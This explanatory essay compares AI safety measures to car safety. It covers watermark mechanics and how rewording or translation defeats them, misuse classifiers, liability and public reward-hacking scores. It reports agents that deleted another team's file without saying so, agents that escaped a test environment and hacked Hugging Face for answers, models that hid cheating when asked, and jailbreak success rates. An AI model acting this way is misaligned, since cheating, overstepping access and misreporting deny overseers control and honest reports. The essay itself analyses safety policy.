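OpenAI gave technical reasons for waiting. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said its text watermark coped well with paraphrasing but that bad actors could easily defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. The company also feared that the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong results across a large volume of text. A spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had important risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024).

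According to The Decoder, OpenAI staff decided in June 2024 to look at less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, and thought the company would lose credibility without one.

### How the mark works and why editing weakens it

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. When several next words would do equally well, a random number normally determines which one the model picks. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that a watermarked model replaces this number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches it more often than it would by chance.

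For example, the key might determine whether "The weather today was cold and" is followed by "overcast" or "grey". But "2 + 2 =" has only one good answer, so there is no choice of words that could carry a watermark. For the same reason, computer code and factual passages carry a weaker watermark than most other writing.

Longer passages are easier to identify. In a simple model, each marked token adds an average of μ to a score, with random variation σ. Over n tokens the signal grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only in proportion to √n. The score's distance from chance, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

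z = (μ/σ)·√n

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's current watermark. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). In the simple model, a detector with a 1% target flags a passage only when z is above 2.33, and an 80% detection rate implies an average z of about 3.17. Doubling the length would raise the average z to 4.48 and the detection rate to 98%. The measured rate is a little lower, probably because some passages allow less choice of words. Detection was much worse for mathematics.

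Changing one word in a watermarked text spoils the check on that word and on the next few, because their random numbers depended on it. Suppose a watermark bases each word choice on the three words before it, and an editor changes a quarter of the words at random. A choice can still be checked only if all four words are unchanged, which happens 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of the time. OpenAI's method may differ in detail, but this helps explain how changing 25% of the words could cut detection to 17%.

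False positives are also a problem. If a school checks 1,000 essays of 300 words, and a watermarked chatbot wrote 10 of them, the detector would flag on average 9.5 of those and 9.9 of the other 990, so about half the accused students would be innocent. If the chatbot wrote 100 of the essays, about 91% of the accusations would be right. The school could demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more of the chatbot's essays.

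### What changed in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a code of practice on how to comply.

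Anthropic and OpenAI both announced text watermarks within about two months of that date, and both gave the law as the reason.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | By August 13, 2026 | October 5, 2026 |
| On by default | Worldwide, starting with new models | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU |
| Outside developers who build on the models | No regional exception at launch | Can switch it on anywhere, for some models |
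| Who can use the detector | Access planned for outside users | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

OpenAI's regional rollout is the best evidence on why it delayed text watermarking. It offers the same chatbot in the US and Europe, and editing weakens the watermark equally in both places, yet OpenAI made watermarking a default only where the law requires marking. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, but the company released it anyway once it had a legal duty to comply. Those limitations may explain more of the earlier delay than this suggests, because the 2024 watermark may have been better or worse than the new one.

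The law also had effects outside Europe. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region, though it may restrict it later. In the United States, no federal law requires AI companies to watermark their output. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the think tank CEPA. An American who wants to know whether ChatGPT wrote an essay therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's choices.

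Google is an important exception because it did not wait for the European duty. By 2024 its researchers had tried SynthID, a text watermark, on some of its Gemini chatbot's live traffic. They found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers, according to Anthropic, which uses a version of the same method. The test measured answer quality, so it can't show how many users would leave for fear of detection. Information Age found reports of people cancelling Claude subscriptions over the watermark in 2026, but gave no total.

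OpenAI also began marking images long before it marked text. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it attached signed records of origin to images in 2024, well before the European duty began. It added invisible watermarks to images in May 2026 and extended them to audio on July 31, two days before the duty began. OpenAI said that images and audio posed greater risks than text. Customers probably also objected less, since people who make images with AI are less likely to need to submit them as their own homework.

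Even a universal watermark would mostly catch people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI. The Next Web (2026) points out that someone can paste marked text into a second model and ask for a rewrite. Determined pilots could also get around DJI's flight blocks, but the blocks still stopped many careless ones. A watermark could likewise help a publisher sort large amounts of ordinary text, provided nobody treats a missing mark as proof of human writing. The law also requires marks to be interoperable as far as is technically feasible, an issue relevant to the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026). For now, each company's detector recognises only its own mark, so a publisher would have to run several to check text thoroughly.

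### Safeguards that companies adopted without a mandate

Anthropic has delayed products for safety reasons when no law required it to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which try to detect and block dangerous requests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

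These steps require more sacrifice than a statement of principles. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought about safety.

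Commercial pressure usually works against AI safety features, and a classifier that filters chatbot requests shows why. A chatbot might receive 100 million requests a day, of which 100 seek serious help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would make 95 correct refusals and about 100,000 wrong ones. Each wrong refusal annoys a customer, perhaps a biology student with an innocent question, who can switch to a rival's chatbot within seconds. The correct refusals mostly benefit strangers, so a company that cared only about sales would loosen the filter. But a better filter can reduce both kinds of error, so the work Anthropic is waiting for may also be good for business.

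In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies can compete on safety in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, demand for safety can come from skilled staff even when customers don't ask for it. This source of demand would have no close equivalent among mower buyers.

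Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is enough. Applicants may praise a practice to seem like a good fit, which would mislead rival companies about its importance. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages companies to race towards more powerful AI while they compete on safety. Amodei partly agrees, writing that leading the field makes it easier to influence rivals but also speeds everyone up. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

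Anthropic also faced outside pressure. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition's statement that it was not a safe AI lab. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and their House leader had called AI regulation a top priority. As with automatic emergency braking (AEB), a company can act before a law requires it to, partly because it expects that law to come.

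Companies can also do less voluntarily than their leaders want the law to require. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. It may want to test the idea first, but a company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals, while a rule would delay them all.

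One company's delay may do little to slow the whole field. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay can still help the company protect its own model, which was the stated purpose.

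### Who is harmed, and who can sue

Child-safety features are a test of whether lawsuits can replace a mandate. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. That December, days after other families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT the next month.

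The features came after the lawsuits, but a few days is too short to build and test a new model, so Character.AI had probably begun the work earlier. The lawsuits may have affected when it announced the results or how far it went. The companies also faced pressure from news coverage and regulators. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the next month. The order of events is consistent with liability having an effect, but it isn't enough to separate that effect from those of news coverage and regulation.

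These cases are unusually well suited to lawsuits because they have an identifiable victim, a parent who can bring the claim, and often a complete record of the conversation. The harm from a missing watermark is much more diffuse. A teacher who unknowingly grades a chatbot's essay has lost little that a court would compensate. A student wrongly accused because of a detector's result has a much clearer grievance, and might blame the company that supplied the detector. Unless a law requires watermarks, then, fear of lawsuits gives companies more reason to leave them out than to add them.

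The largest harms create another problem, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a harm costs H and the company is worth W, the share it can pay is at most

W/H

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth having. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $1 billion a year. The company would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even if every victim could sue and courts always found the company liable.

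Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. The EU's revised liability directive, which treats AI software as a product, will help some injured people bring claims, but they still can't collect more than the company is able to pay.

### Whether public scores could work as they did for cars

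Buyers now have a way to compare some of these risks. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which is when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to reach its goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

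Gray Swan tests each agent in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments and runs every variant five times. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table lists some of the results, most of which appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
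| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the choice of tasks may explain small differences, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google DeepMind's two results are also far apart, so the company evidently knows how to do better than its worst product, as Acura did when it offered driver assistance only in a model's top trims. Cost, age or a different training method might explain why Flash did worse.

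Ratings have a good chance of reducing this kind of cheating because the customer is often the victim. A business that gives an agent 20 similar tasks a day would see cheating about once every six days if the agent cheats on 0.8% of them, and more than 12 times a day if it cheats on 62.8%, so it has a strong reason to check the score before buying. The leaders had low rates before the tracker existed, so customer demand or the companies' own testing probably matters too.

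Scores for misuse have less commercial pull, since the victims would mostly be strangers. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards succeeds in obtaining help with chemical weapons. The figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If p is the chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

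1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can block an account after the first few, but even Astra wouldn't stop a persistent attacker by itself. A model that refused every request would get the best possible score, 0%, so buyers would also need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests.

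Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is an encouraging precedent. It mainly protects people outside the car, yet it spread quickly after the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made it a condition of its awards. Buyers who wanted an award-winning car for other reasons got the pedestrian protection too. An AI rating could do the same by giving its top grade only to models that do well on tests for both cheating and misuse.

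Carmakers can prepare for safety tests more easily than AI developers can. IIHS publishes its methods in detail, so a carmaker can run the same crash test itself. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder to design a model for the test, but also harder for outsiders to check whether the test is fair. Unlike a bumper in a crash test, a capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

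A score on ordinary tasks could still reveal something about behavior on more serious ones. Cawley (2026) makes this argument in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic research from August 2026 supports it, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

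Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between the models. A graded score would, and it would also let the best company advertise its result and give the worst one a reason to improve.

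It is too early to know whether the tracker will change what developers do. The next versions of Grok and Gemini Flash will give a fair indication. If they cheat much less, Gray Swan could compare that improvement with progress on behaviour it had not scored publicly before. A much larger gain on the published test would suggest that developers were responding to the score, but it could also mean that the models had learned to pass this test without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere.

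### The Paris Call

A shared promise is another possible substitute for a mandate. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

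The carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic emergency braking was easier to check than the Paris Call, because it named a track test, a percentage of vehicles and a date. The Paris Call sets no deadline, and a slow company can argue that outside testing of a particular model was not appropriate. Because Google and Meta did not sign, the signatories also risk losing customers to rivals that made no such promise, just as OpenAI's survey suggested that it could lose some if it were the only company to add a watermark.

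Like the Paris Call, the carmakers' first promise had no date, but within six months they had agreed on deadlines and nearly all the other carmakers had joined. The Paris Call could develop in the same way. In a stronger version, companies might promise that, from July 2027, an outside body will test every new frontier model before release and publish the results within 30 days. Anyone could then see which companies had kept their promise, although it would still need a definition of a frontier model and a meaningful test.

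### Where the comparison with cars fails

AI companies can add a feature far faster than carmakers, who have to wait for people to replace their cars. OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text in the EU within weeks, and its users did not need to buy anything. If a company runs the model on its own computers, there is hardly any wait for users to replace old products, so slow replacement can hardly explain why few products have a safeguard. When a chatbot lacks a safeguard that works, the reason is that the company hasn't switched it on.

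A company can remove an AI safety feature as quickly as it added it, much as DJI replaced its drones' flight blocks with warnings. A car sold with automatic emergency braking usually keeps it for life, even if the maker loses interest. Users of an online chatbot may never learn that a filter has become weaker. Regular retesting therefore matters more for AI than for cars, because a single test at launch is a poor guide to the product people will have six months later.

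Models that people can download are more like cars in one respect, because the developer can't update the copies already in use. But someone who runs a model on their own computer can often remove a watermark or a filter. InternetUA lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers on Gray Swan's cheating test. A rule that applied only to the big online services would not cover downloaded copies.

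AI also changes while people are still measuring it. PARTS could study AEB over nine model years because a 2023 car still brakes for much the same hazards as a 2015 one. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new one may be able to do things the old safeguards weren't meant to stop. So proof that a filter worked on last year's model is only weak evidence that it will work on this year's. If AI rules took as long as federal car-safety rules, a requirement to use a particular filter could be out of date before it applied. A rule that required models to achieve a certain result in testing would last longer, but someone would have to keep making the test harder.

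Carmakers could also sell imperfect AEB and correct its software later without doing intolerable harm in the meantime. The same approach works for watermarks and for agents that might delete the wrong file. It is too dangerous for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the first clear failure might kill more people than all of AEB's false positives have.
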